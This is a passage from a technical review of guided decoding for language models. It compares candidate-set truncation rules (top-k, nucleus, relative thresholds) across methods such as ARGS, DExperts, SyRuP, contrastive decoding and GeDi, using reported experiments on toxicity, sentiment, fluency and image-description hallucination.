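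The differences of eight or nine points may not mean much. If each run used 420 texts, as the main topic test did, and the spreads are standard deviations, the averages have standard errors of about 1 to 3 points. Chance would rarely produce such gaps if the texts were independent, but they shared 20 opening phrases. The averages are also sensitive to extreme cases. With 400 candidates, the spread is larger than the average, so a few very surprising texts could have raised that average a lot.

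FUDGE's second cut also makes this a weak test of set size, because the method sampled from only ten tokens whether the first cut kept 100 or 400. A token ranked between 201 and 400 could be sampled only if guidance lifted it into the top ten. If such a token had a probability of 0.00001 and the tenth-placed token had 0.01, the classifier would have to rate the unlikely token more than a thousand times as highly as the other. Most of the extra candidates probably could not be sampled, and the few that could were ones the classifier strongly favoured.

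Khanov and colleagues compared 10 candidates with 40 at several guidance weights. They found only slight differences in average reward, diversity and similarity to the prompt, and concluded that a large number of candidates may not be necessary. They didn't measure perplexity or grammar, so using 40 candidates could have produced somewhat clumsier sentences without affecting their results.

Greedy selection can also produce the same text from different candidate sets, because an extra candidate changes the output only if it scores higher than every other candidate. In the film example, ARGS would pick "good" at any weight below about 2, whether it had four candidates or six.

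At high guidance weights, reward and coherence declined about as much with 10 candidates as with 40, so removing the tokens ranked 11 to 40 seems to have done little to prevent the decline. The tokens that caused it may have been among the top ten.

### Twenty candidates against fifty

Deng and Raffel ran a cleaner test of set size, because their method samples from the same set it scores without narrowing it further. They compared 20 candidates with 50 at seven guidance weights while steering GPT-2 Large away from toxic text. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score. The table shows the average of these scores at five of the weights, along with perplexity measured by the larger GPT-2 XL.

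| Guidance weight | Toxicity, k = 20 | Toxicity, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 50 | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.267 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 0.183 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 1.35 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.146 | 13.7 | 19.0 | 1.38 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 15.9 | 23.6 | 1.48 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 20.0 | 32.8 | 1.64 |

Sampling from 50 tokens instead of 20 raised perplexity at every weight and barely changed toxicity. Deng and Raffel attribute the higher perplexity to the additional unlikely words. At a weight of 10, though, much of the increase probably has little to do with guidance, because unguided text also becomes less predictable when sampled from more tokens. Unguided runs at both sizes would have measured this effect.

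The growth of the ratio is more informative. The gap widened from 34% to 64% as the weight increased, and only stronger guidance can explain this because the sizes of the two sets stayed the same. We would expect this if a scorer's errors do more damage when the candidate set contains a larger number of unlikely tokens.

The wider set did have an advantage when the aim was to change the sentiment of a text. Starting from negative prompts and using a weight of 60, the method produced positive continuations 53% of the time with 20 candidates and 64% with 50. But perplexity was also much higher with 50, at 39 against 25. It is fairer to compare runs with similar perplexity, even if their weights differ:

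- At a perplexity of 21 to 22, the smaller set gave 51% positive continuations and the larger set 42%.
- At a perplexity of 25, the results were nearly equal, at 53% and 52%.
- The larger set then went on to 64% as perplexity rose to 39. The smaller set was not tested at such high perplexities, but its gains were already slowing.

Steering positive prompts toward negative text gave a similar crossover, at a perplexity of about 23. So 20 candidates were better for moderate steering and 50 for the strongest steering in the test. The larger set may help here because turning a negative text positive sometimes takes a word that the base model ranks below 20th, while avoiding toxic words leaves plenty of ordinary ones to choose from. Perplexity tends to be lower for any narrow set, so these perplexity comparisons don't establish that people would find the narrower set's text better written.

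### Sets chosen to protect fluency

More recent methods limit the candidates explicitly for fluency. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) revises a whole draft over several passes, using a classifier's gradients to propose replacement tokens. It accepts proposals only from the base model's top k at each position, partly "to further ensure fluency". Values of k from 100 to 250 worked fairly well. Larger values weakened control, apparently because the search became harder, and smaller values left too few combinations to explore. Of the settings tested, only the guidance weight produced a trade-off between fluency and control.

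*Token-level Accept or Reject* (2025), in which a small model accepts or rejects the base model's candidate tokens, found that larger candidate sets helped. Moving from k = 10 with a nucleus of 0.7 to k = 40 with a nucleus of 0.9 increased the gain in preference rate from 27% to 44% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 21% to 34% for a model with 1 billion. Both limits changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also did not measure fluency separately from preference.

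*SyRuP*, from July 2026, gives the most direct statement of the purpose. It restricts guidance to the top k so that steering doesn't override the base model's fluency. At each step it picks the candidate with the highest value of

ℓ(v) + λ_r·r(v) + λ_c·Δ(v)

Here ℓ(v) is the base model's raw score for the token, which differs from log p(v) only by a constant at each step. The reward r(v) comes from a small scorer trained to recognise responses that follow the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The last term, Δ(v), is how much ℓ(v) rises when the real system prompt replaces a neutral one. The default settings are k = 10, λ_r = 0.05 and λ_c = 2.

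*SyRuP* varied the number of candidates and the reward weight separately. A language model graded the responses from 1 to 5 on how well they followed the system prompt, and the unguided model averaged 3.25.

| Candidates, with reward weight 0.05 | Score | Reward weight, with 10 candidates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.903 | 0.01 | 3.949 |
| 5 | 3.930 | 0.05 | 3.958 |
| 10 | 3.958 | 0.10 | 3.902 |
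| 20 | 3.937 | 0.20 | 3.604 |
| 50 | 3.915 | 0.50 | 2.148 |
| 100 | 3.894 | 1.00 | 1.424 |

The number of candidates hardly affected the score. Scores were highest with 10 candidates and slightly lower with fewer or more, but they differed by at most 0.064 points. On a smaller set of questions used to choose the settings, they differed by at most 0.035 points and the order was different, with 50 candidates giving almost the same score as 10.

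One reason is that the method seldom picks a token far down the base model's list. About 10% of the tokens it chose were not ranked first by the base model or by either guidance signal, and even these had an average rank of 2.45 in the base model's list. If guidance rarely picks a token beyond the first few, limits of 10 and 100 will usually lead to the same text.

The reward weight mattered far more than the number of candidates. At 0.5, ten times the default, the score was more than a point below the unguided model's, and at 1.0 it was close to the minimum, even though the method still chose only among the base model's top ten tokens. The scores measured how well responses followed instructions, so they don't show directly that the text became incoherent. But a fall that large suggests that the responses had serious flaws, and *SyRuP* warns that guidance can favour high-reward tokens over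 fluent ones despite the top-k limit.

This result fits the ARGS comparison. Even with only ten candidates, a scorer can still make the text much worse, because when the base model is nearly certain of the next token, the tenth candidate may fit almost as badly as the thousandth.

### From two tokens to the whole vocabulary

None of these tests of token-by-token guidance used more than 400 candidates, so none measured how much harm is prevented by restricting the candidates. A fuller test would run from k = 2, the smallest set in which guidance can affect the choice of token, to the whole vocabulary. The small sets would show how much reward is lost when good tokens are excluded, and the full vocabulary would show what happens without the restriction.

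The test would need to vary the guidance weight as well. *SyRuP* changed the number of candidates only at a mild reward weight, where the limit rarely mattered, and tried strong weights only with ten candidates. Trying three candidates at a weight of 0.5 would have shown whether a smaller set can prevent the collapse. The test would also need unguided runs at each size, to separate the effect of guidance from the effect of sampling from more tokens.

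Grammar, repetition and human judgements would be better measures than perplexity alone. Comparing candidate sets at the same reward would also be more useful than comparing them at the same weight, since a wider set usually gets more reward from a given weight. Scoring the full vocabulary would once have taken too much compute, but a scorer that rates every token in one run makes it practical.

If unlikely tokens cause most of the damage, fluency should drop once the candidate set passes a certain size, and that size should be smaller when the guidance weight is higher. If strongly guided text breaks down almost as badly with three candidates as with a thousand, the main problem is the scorer's errors on likely tokens, which no choice of k will fix.

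## Should the candidate set shrink when the base model is confident?

When the base model is nearly certain of the next token, even its second choice may be a bad one. Shrinking the candidate set at these steps keeps the scorer from promoting bad tokens, and expanding it when the base model is unsure lets the scorer choose among more options. Simple arithmetic favours this approach over a fixed number of candidates. The experimental evidence is thinner, and it suggests that some gains attributed to guidance may have come from narrowing the candidate set, which can improve results on its own.

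### Three rules on the same predictions

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens however confident the base model is, while a nucleus and a relative threshold both keep fewer when it is more confident. The table shows what each rule keeps for three possible predictions.

| Base model's prediction | Top-10 | Nucleus of 0.95 | Relative threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.97, the rest sharing 0.03 | 10 tokens, nine of them poor | 1 token | 1 token |
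| 1,000 tokens at 0.001 each | 10 tokens, with 1% of the probability | 950 tokens | All 1,000 tokens |
| One token at 0.90 and 10,000 at 0.00001 each | 10 tokens, nine of them poor | 5,001 tokens | 1 token |

In the first row, a token needs a probability of at least 0.097 to pass the threshold. The other tokens share 0.03, so none of them qualifies, but top-10 still keeps nine of them. In the second row, the base model gives 1,000 tokens equal probability. Top-10 discards 99% of the probability, and the nucleus drops 50 tokens that are as likely as the ones it keeps.

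In the third row, the top token's probability is just below 0.95, so the nucleus also includes 5,000 tokens that are each 90,000 times less likely. This is a weakness in guided decoding because a scorer that rates 5,000 unlikely tokens will probably overrate some of them, even though together they hold only 5% of the probability.

With a threshold of 0.1, the set has only one token whenever the top token's probability exceeds 1/1.1, or about 91%, because all the others together then have less than a tenth of the top token's probability. Guidance can't affect the choice at such a step.

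The threshold also has drawbacks. In the film example, it keeps tokens with a probability of at least 0.04, which excludes "superb". Lowering it to 0.02 would include "superb" and still exclude "!!!", but lowering it to 0.002 would include both. Scoring 1,000 candidates can also take a lot of compute, so a decoder may need to cap their number too.

Evidence from unguided sampling is mixed. *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) introduced the relative threshold as a sampling rule called min-p, and found that people rated creative writing sampled with it above writing from nucleus sampling for both quality and diversity. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the rule's advantage appears mainly at high temperatures, where every sampling method scores worse than at ordinary settings. But the dispute has little bearing on guided decoding, which can promote tokens that ordinary sampling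 would almost never pick.

### How a fixed k can fail

Suppose a greedy guided decoder uses ten candidates and a guidance weight of 1.5, as in ARGS. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has 0.00001, their log-probabilities differ by log(99,000), or 11.5. The decoder then picks the tenth token once its rating exceeds the top token's by 11.5 / 1.5 = 7.7.

Whether that could happen depends on the scorer. A difference of 7.7 is only 2.2 standard deviations for the most widely spread ratings in Christian and colleagues' study, but it would be practically impossible for the most narrowly spread ratings. Doubling the guidance weight would halve the required difference to 3.8.

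With a threshold of 0.1, every chosen token is at least a tenth as likely as the top one, so their natural log-probabilities differ by at most 2.3 nats. This limit holds for every scorer and guidance weight, whereas a fixed k guarantees no such limit.

But the limit is loose. At w = 1.5, a token right at the threshold outscores the top token if its rating is just 1.5 higher. The losses can also add up to as much as 230 nats over 100 tokens. The guided text's perplexity under the base model can be up to ten times what it would be if every chosen token had been as likely as the top one at its step.

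### DExperts and the order of operations

DExperts, the method of Liu and colleagues, cuts the base model's candidates first and then adds guidance to their raw scores:

score(v) = z(v) + w·(z⁺(v) − z⁻(v))

Here z is the base model's score, z⁺ is the score from an "expert" trained on harmless comments, and z⁻ is the score from an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the anti-expert scores "her" higher than "his", so subtracting z⁻ lowers the score of "her" relative to "his".

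Cutting the candidate set before applying guidance matters even more when the set adapts to confidence than it does for top-k. If the cut comes after guidance, the set adapts to the guided distribution's confidence, which may come from the scorer's mistake. In the film example at w = 3, "!!!" has 93% of the guided probability, so a nucleus of 0.9 taken after guidance would contain only "!!!". The same nucleus taken before guidance contains "good", "long" and "bad", and guidance then gives "good" a probability of 96%.

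Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text with w = 2 and a nucleus of 0.9. The average worst toxicity score in 25 attempts fell from 0.527 to 0.314, while perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4. Human raters found the guided text as fluent as the unguided text.

They also tried a version without the expert, replacing z⁺ with the base model's score. Toxicity was 0.352, but perplexity rose to 52.0 and the text contained fewer distinct word sequences. The cut and the weight were the same in both versions, so the difference in fluency must come from the guidance.

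### Two errors in contrastive decoding

*Contrastive Decoding* introduced the relative threshold as a safeguard, under the name "adaptive plausibility constraint". The method contrasts a large model with a small one because small models are more prone to repetition and drift. Its score is

log p(v) − log p_small(v)

This is the guided rule with w = 1 and −log p_small(v) as the rating. The score makes two kinds of error.

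One problem with scoring tokens by the log ratio of the two models' probabilities is that it can promote nonsense such as "NetMessage". The large model gave this token a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The ratio is 37,500, so the token's score was about 10.5, the highest of all.

The score can also reject tokens that are obviously right. Once a text contains "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The ending therefore scores almost zero (0.0006), while a bad token would score 0.69 if the large model gave it just twice the probability that the small model did.

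A threshold of 0.1 corrects both errors. "NetMessage" is far too unlikely to pass, and after "unic" only "orn" can pass, so it is chosen whatever its score. A top-10 rule would probably remove "NetMessage" too, but it would keep nine other tokens alongside "orn", any of which could outscore it. This is the clearest reason to shrink the set when the base model is confident.

The paper also tested the method on GPT-2 XL without the threshold:

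| Measure | With the threshold | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity (1 means no repeated word sequences) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MAUVE (similarity to a collection of human texts) | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Coherence (similarity in meaning to the prompt) | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Perplexity | 17.8 | About 200,000 |

Text without the threshold was nonsense. Even a model that assigned equal probability to all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a perplexity of only about 50,000. The perfect diversity score doesn't indicate good text, since random tokens rarely repeat.

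This is the most dramatic candidate-set ablation in the literature on guided text, but it probably overstates the danger for other scorers. The rating −log p_small(v) has no upper limit and is highest for the tokens to which the small model assigns the lowest probability, such as "NetMessage", which gets a 30. A reward model may make errors in the tail, but it has no built-in tendency to rate the whole tail highly. The test also compared a threshold with no cut, so it doesn't show that a threshold is better than a well-chosen k.

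### Adaptive rules from 2026

Newer rules adapt the cut itself. They often use entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. *Top-b* (2026) uses a relative threshold that becomes looser as entropy rises. Dia (2026), in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, works with the model's raw scores and keeps every token within n standard deviations of the highest one, where

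n = γ × entropy

With γ = 5, a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.97 and 0.03 has an entropy of 0.13, which gives a width of 0.7 standard deviations. A choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens has an entropy of 6.9, which gives a width of 35 standard deviations before the method applies its upper and lower limits. The method therefore restricts the candidate set severely only when the base model is fairly confident.

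During reinforcement learning, a controller chose γ from ten values between 5 and 32. It could also switch truncation off. Dia found this option essential, because training without it sometimes began well and later became unstable. The average gain over sampling without truncation grew with the length allowed for each answer:

| Maximum length in tokens | Average gain on percentage-scored tests | Change in Codeforces programming rating |
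|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | +1.9 points | −59 |
| 16,000 | +3.8 points | +230 |
| 32,000 | +5.2 points | +212 |

The growth fits the idea that small risks at each step add up over a long text. But the baseline used no truncation, so the experiment can't show whether an adaptive cutoff is better than a fixed one. The method also shaped the model's training, so some of the gain may come from what the model learned rather than how it chose tokens afterwards.

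Temperature also affects which tokens pass a threshold. A temperature of 2 replaces every ratio between probabilities with its square root. If a decoder then applies a threshold of 0.1, it keeps tokens with as little as 1% of the top token's original probability. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) avoids this problem by cutting where the sorted raw scores drop sharply, which gives the same set at every temperature. A simpler solution is to apply the threshold before the temperature.

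Adjusting the size of the candidate set at each token may not help. *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) trained a model to choose sampling settings as it wrote. Changing top-k or top-p from token to token produced no qualitatively different behaviour, so the final version changed only the temperature.

A stricter cutoff also excludes more of the tokens people would write. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) measures this with an exclusion rate, the share of tokens in human text that a rule would remove. Comparing rules at the same exclusion rate would be fairer than comparing a k of 10 with a threshold of 0.1, because there is no natural way to convert one number into the other.

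These are all rules for unguided sampling. They make it plausible that an adaptive candidate set would also help under guidance, but a direct test would have to compare it with a fixed k using the same scorer and at the same reward.

### Could the cut alone produce the gains?

If a guided method samples from a restricted set and its baseline samples from the whole vocabulary, better results might come from either the guidance or the restriction. The most thorough tests of this involve models that process images as well as text. These models often hallucinate objects that aren't in the picture, and contrastive decoding has become a popular remedy.

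Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) and self-introspective decoding (SID) each run the same model twice, the second time with a handicap, and add the difference between the two sets of raw scores to the first set. VCD adds noise to the image, ICD adds a misleading instruction, and SID keeps only the parts of the image the model attends to least. The handicapped run is meant to rely more on guesswork, so subtracting its scores should remove guesses. All three methods normally use a relative threshold, often 0.1.

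Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested the threshold without the contrast. They used POPE, a benchmark of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" for which half the correct answers are "yes". In one example, a model gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling from these probabilities would be wrong about one time in eleven. But 8.8% is just under a tenth of 91.2%, so a threshold of 0.1 removes "yes" and the model always answers correctly. The threshold does this by turning sampling into greedy selection, without adding any information about the picture.

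The table shows the average gain in accuracy over plain sampling for questions about three image collections. The GQA column covers three models and the other two columns cover two.

| Method | GQA | COCO | A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold alone | +1.4 points | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| VCD with threshold | +2.0 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| ICD with threshold | +0.9 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| SID with threshold | +1.2 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

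The threshold alone did about as well as ICD and SID. For VCD, it accounts for about 70% of the gain on GQA and 56% on COCO, so Yin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it accounts for nearly all of the gains from contrastive decoding.

They attribute the rest to a bias toward "yes". On COCO, the models said "yes" too rarely, and VCD corrected this. The shift toward "yes" also appeared with greedy decoding, where a threshold alone changes nothing. VCD raised one model's accuracy on a set of COCO questions from 87.1% to 88.6%, but a crude rule that answered "yes" whenever the two probabilities were close reached 89.6% on the same questions, so VCD's gain doesn't necessarily reflect a better reading of the image. On a GQA set where the model already said "yes" too often, VCD lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 78.0%.

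### Whole image descriptions

A yes-or-no question is an unusually easy case for this objection, because the threshold can make the answer greedy in one step. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (July 2026) extended the test to full descriptions of 500 images. At each step they removed tokens below a threshold of 0.1 and sampled from the rest, with no contrast term. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image, so lower is better.

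| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD with threshold | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with threshold | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Threshold alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for every model. On Qwen and InternVL, the threshold alone was nearly as good, and adding the contrast undid most of the threshold's benefit. On LLaVA, SID did slightly better than the threshold alone. With 500 descriptions, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so that difference could easily be chance.

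Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random noise of the same average size and spread. On LLaVA, 51.4% of descriptions mentioned an absent object with noise matched to VCD, compared with 57.2% with VCD itself. The rates were 51.5% with noise matched to SID and 51.8% with SID. If the contrast had carried useful information about the image, noise should have done worse.

Their explanation, that the threshold pushes sampling toward greedy decoding, holds only loosely for long text. They measured how many distinct tokens two answers share, on a scale where 1 means the same tokens. For LLaVA, the overlap between sampled and greedy answers was 0.34 without a threshold and 0.41 with a threshold of 0.1, and the error ranges overlapped. Only a threshold of 1 raised it close to 1, at 0.97. A threshold of 0.1 may help mostly by removing bad tokens, even when the text still differs a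 lot from the greedy text.

### Measuring the contrast before the cut

*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) confirmed that the threshold has an effect of its own. Switching it on reduced hallucination in image descriptions and improved yes-or-no answers for all four contrastive methods tested. But the paper also found that some of the contrasts are useful.

They showed LLaVA 2,000 images, each with five object names, only one of them correct, and measured the contrast before cutting any candidates. The second column of the table gives the share of questions on which the contrast favoured the correct object over the average wrong one. The fourth method, attentional vision calibration (AvisC), weakens the second run by keeping only the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention.

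| Method | Contrast favours the correct object | Accuracy at w = 1 | Accuracy at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

The contrast usually shifted predictions in the right direction with ICD, SID and AvisC, but in the wrong direction more often than not with VCD. ICD, SID and AvisC improved accuracy in a smaller test on 200 images with the threshold switched off, so the threshold can't explain those gains. Accuracy was 70.0% without contrast, 68.5% with VCD, 72.0% with ICD, 76.5% with SID and 80.5% with AvisC.

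SID gained ten points at w = 1, but about a quarter of its adjustments favoured the wrong objects, and tripling w magnified these errors.

The results for SID only seem to conflict with those of Bendre and colleagues, because the two studies addressed different questions. Among questions that LLaVA answered with "yes", Bendre and colleagues found that SID raised the log-odds of "yes" by 3.11 when the object was present and by 1.61 when it was absent. Both changes favor "yes", so they don't help with a yes-or-no question. But when two objects compete, the one that is present gains 1.5 more in log-odds, which could decide the answer.

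There are two reasons not to treat *CONCOR* as a full rebuttal. First, its baseline sampled the answers. A contrast that only exaggerated the model's existing preferences would also beat sampling, so the method needs to be compared with greedy decoding. Second, success at a single choice did not always carry over to longer text. AvisC had the best results on the five-way questions, but 48.0% of its full image descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 46.4% without contrast. When Chen and colleagues had the model continue without contrast from an opening written by AvisC instead of its own, it hallucinated more in the rest of the description.

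### What carries over to reward guidance

Contrastive decoding and reward guidance are closely related mathematically. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) shows that when contrastive decoding compares versions of a model from before and after preference training, the difference between their log-probabilities equals the reward implied by that training, up to a scaling factor. The same question about credit therefore applies to both methods.

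The answer may differ for a reward model, though, because its ratings come from a different source. VCD gets its ratings by blurring an image, which is meant to make the model's mistakes more obvious, while a reward model learns its ratings from human preferences. VCD's ratings work no better than noise, but a reward model's could be much better or have quite different faults.

Several text experiments already include a suitable control. Liu and colleagues sampled unguided GPT-2 with the same nucleus cut of 0.9 that they used for DExperts, so the fall in toxicity must come from the guidance. Deng and Raffel kept the candidate set at 20 tokens while raising the guidance weight, and toxicity fell steadily, so the cut alone clearly can't explain that fall either.

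For greedy methods such as ARGS, cutting the candidate set can't by itself improve on greedy decoding, because top-k, nucleus and threshold rules all keep the top token. The same is true of *SyRuP*, which becomes ordinary greedy decoding when both of its guidance weights are zero. The cut alone also can't explain the original results for contrastive decoding, which searches for high-scoring text instead of sampling it. On news text, greedy decoding with GPT-2 XL had a diversity score of 0.04, and adding a threshold would not have changed any tokens, while contrastive decoding scored 0.92.

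*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) tested truncation alone on text. When the model sampled one solution per problem, truncation alone improved on ordinary sampling, as it did for images. When the model took the most common answer from many sampled solutions, truncation alone didn't help, but adding the contrast did. *LoopCD* (2026), which contrasts later and earlier passes through the same network, includes a noise control with the same truncation threshold of 0.1, so truncation can't explain any difference between the method and the control.

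Open-ended writing also differs from answering questions about images, which usually have a right answer that greedy decoding tends to find. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiments, greedy text usually ended in a repetition loop. A cut that moves decoding closer to greedy may therefore make a story or conversation worse, even though it makes a description of a photograph more accurate.

The objection is strongest when a guided method is credited with fluency, because a small candidate set lowers perplexity on its own. Deng and Raffel's gently guided text had a perplexity of 12.5 with 20 candidates. Liu and colleagues measured 25.5 for unguided text from the same base model, using the same judging model but a nucleus of 0.9. The 20-token limit is a much more likely reason that the guided text had roughly half the perplexity than steering away from toxicity is.

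## How did GeDi keep text readable with a guidance weight of 30?

GeDi's weight of 30 is much weaker than it looks because the method divides the evidence behind each rating by the length of the text. By the hundredth token, it may have about the same effect as a weight of 0.15 in DExperts. GeDi also picked tokens greedily in most tests and penalised repetition, which probably helped keep the text readable. Its developers found that people usually rated the guided text about as fluent as unguided text. But when another group later tested GeDi on short texts, its perplexity was more than twice the base model's.

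The method first appeared in a preprint, *GeDi* (2020). Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2021) published a revised version under the same title, with slightly different rules and more tests.

### Class probabilities from two runs

GeDi's scorer is a small language model trained on labelled texts. Each text begins with a code for its label, such as "positive" or "negative", so the model learns to predict different words after different codes. At each generation step, GeDi runs this model twice on the text so far, once with the wanted code and once with the opposite code. Each run gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

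Bayes' rule turns these two probabilities into the chance that the text has the wanted label. If the labels are equally common and the text so far favours neither, the class probability for token v is

c(v) = p₊(v) / (p₊(v) + p₋(v))

where p₊ comes from the run with the wanted code and p₋ from the other run. Krause and colleagues illustrate this with "The party was". The scorer gives "amazing" a probability of 0.09 with the positive code and 0.01 with the negative code, so its class probability is 0.9. "Cinematic" gets 0.2 with both codes, because the scorer learned from film reviews, so its class probability is only 0.5. The comparison cancels the scorer's general preference for film vocabulary. When the scorer wrote its own continuations of book chapters, raters thought 61% of them resembled film reviews. Fewer than 5% of GeDi's continuations did.

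GeDi then combines the class probability with the base model's probability:

q(v) ∝ p(v)·c(v)^ω

This is FUDGE's rule with a weight of ω instead of 1. A weight of 30 would be extreme if class probabilities differed as much as those of "amazing" and "cinematic", because it would turn their ratio of 1.8 into 1.8³⁰, which is more than 45 million.

GeDi scores the whole vocabulary with two runs of the scorer, so it doesn't need a small candidate set to save computation. With a 345-million-parameter scorer and GPT-2 XL as the base model, guidance increased the time per token from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds.

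### Dividing by the length of the text

Evidence about the label accumulates as the text grows. Let d(v) = log p₊(v) − log p₋(v) be the evidence from a candidate token v, and let D be the sum of d over the tokens already written. Under the plain form of Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the wanted label are D + d(v).

In a long text, D far outweighs d(v). If each of 100 tokens favours the wanted label by 0.1, D is 10 and the class probability is about 0.99995 for nearly any next token. Krause and colleagues found that class probabilities often reached 0 or 1 for all candidates, which left no useful signal. The formula also implies that guidance can become too strong. If D is −10, all the class probabilities are close to zero, but the ratios between them are still large. At ω = 30, one extra unit of d(v) would then multiply a token's weight by nearly e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

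GeDi avoids both problems by dividing by the token's position t:

log-odds = a·(D + d(v)) / t

The preprint's version learns the scale a, and the published version leaves it out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

The purpose was to keep the class probabilities informative, but the division also weakens the guidance as the text grows. We can derive by how much. The slope of log c(v) with respect to the log-odds is 1 − P, where P is the current class probability, and the slope of the log-odds with respect to d(v) is a/t. Small differences in d(v) therefore have an effective weight of

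ω·(1 − P)·a/t

With ω = 30, a = 1 and P = 0.5, the multiplier on the log ratio is 15/t, or 1.5 at the tenth token and 0.15 at the hundredth. DExperts multiplies the same kind of log ratio by a constant 2. By this measure, GeDi's guidance is stronger than DExperts' for the first seven tokens and weaker after that.

In the film example, let the earlier ratings be the values of d(v), and let the text before the new token be neutral. The absurd "!!!" has a probability of 0.1% without guidance. With guidance, its probability varies greatly depending on where it would appear.

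| Position of the new token | Effective weight | Guided probability of "!!!" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.75 | 81% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 8.4% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.2% |

The division therefore gives little protection at the start of a text. It also acts as a guidance schedule, although GeDi didn't introduce it as one.

The effective weight also depends on P, the current probability that the text has the wanted label. When P reaches 0.9, the weight is a fifth of its value at 0.5, so GeDi guides the text less strongly once it clearly has the wanted label. When the text clearly has the opposite label, the weight approaches twice its value at 0.5.

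These numbers depend on whether t includes the prompt's tokens. The published algorithm starts at t = 1, with no reference to a prompt. If t counts only new tokens, guidance is very strong for the first few tokens after any prompt. If t also counts the prompt, a 40-token prompt keeps the effective weight on neutral text below 0.4 from the first new token. The learned scale a in the preprint adds more uncertainty, because doubling it doubles the effective weight when P is 0.5.

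### A filter that steers harder

After weighting the tokens, GeDi removes some of them. The filter resembles nucleus sampling, but it ranks tokens by the scorer's class probability instead of the base model's probability. In the preprint's version, it works as follows:

1. Rank all tokens by class probability, from highest to lowest.
2. Keep the smallest group from the top of the list that holds at least ρ = 0.2 of the guided distribution.
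3. Also keep every token with a class probability above τ = 0.8.
4. Give all other tokens probability zero and rescale the rest.

The table applies these steps to the film example at position 20.

| Token | Base probability | Class probability | After weighting | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| !!! | 0.001 | 0.550 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| superb | 0.009 | 0.525 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| good | 0.400 | 0.512 | 59.1% | 93.7% |
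| fine | 0.090 | 0.506 | 9.2% | 0 |
| long | 0.300 | 0.500 | 21.1% | 0 |
| bad | 0.200 | 0.488 | 6.6% | 0 |

"!!!" and "superb" together hold only about 4% of the guided distribution, so the filter adds "good" to reach 20%. No class probability exceeds 0.8, so step 3 adds nothing. The filter keeps the nonsense token "!!!" and removes "fine" and "long", which both make good English. A top-3 cut by the base model would instead keep "good", "long" and "bad".

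Unlike the base-model cuts in DExperts, the filter is therefore not a fluency safeguard. Krause and colleagues say they added it because it was "beneficial for steering generation more aggressively".

The 20% requirement limits the damage, since rescaling can make a token at most five times as likely as it was after weighting. But that can still make a bad token certain. If "!!!" had a probability of 20% in the guided distribution and "good" had 60%, the filter would keep only "!!!".

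The exemption for class probabilities above τ probably acts more like an on/off switch for the whole filter. With a = 1, a class probability above 0.8 requires the evidence to average more than 1.39 per token over the whole text. In a long text, one new token can hardly change that average, so usually either nearly all candidates pass and the filter removes almost nothing, or nearly none pass.

The published version drops this exemption and redefines ρ as the share of the guided distribution that the filter may discard. It sets ρ to 0.8 for detoxifying GPT-2, so the filter again keeps at least 20%, and to 0.7 for sentiment, so the filter keeps at least 30%.

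### Samples that ended early

The preprint of *GeDi* reports that samples ended too early during detoxification. Stopping is one way to avoid writing anything toxic. *GeDi* fixed this by adding a bias of 2 to the class prior and raising τ from 0.8 to 0.97.

If the bias favours the non-toxic class, this repair mainly weakens the weighting. On neutral text, adding 2 to the log-odds raises the class probability P from 0.5 to 0.88. The factor 1 − P then falls from 0.5 to 0.12, which cuts the effective weight to about a quarter of its previous value.

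The new τ of 0.97 exempts almost the same tokens from the filter as before. A class probability of 0.8 corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, and adding 2 gives 3.39, or a probability of 0.967. The close match with 0.97 supports the assumption about the direction of the bias and suggests that a weight of 30 was too strong for detoxification, even with the division by length.

### What human raters found

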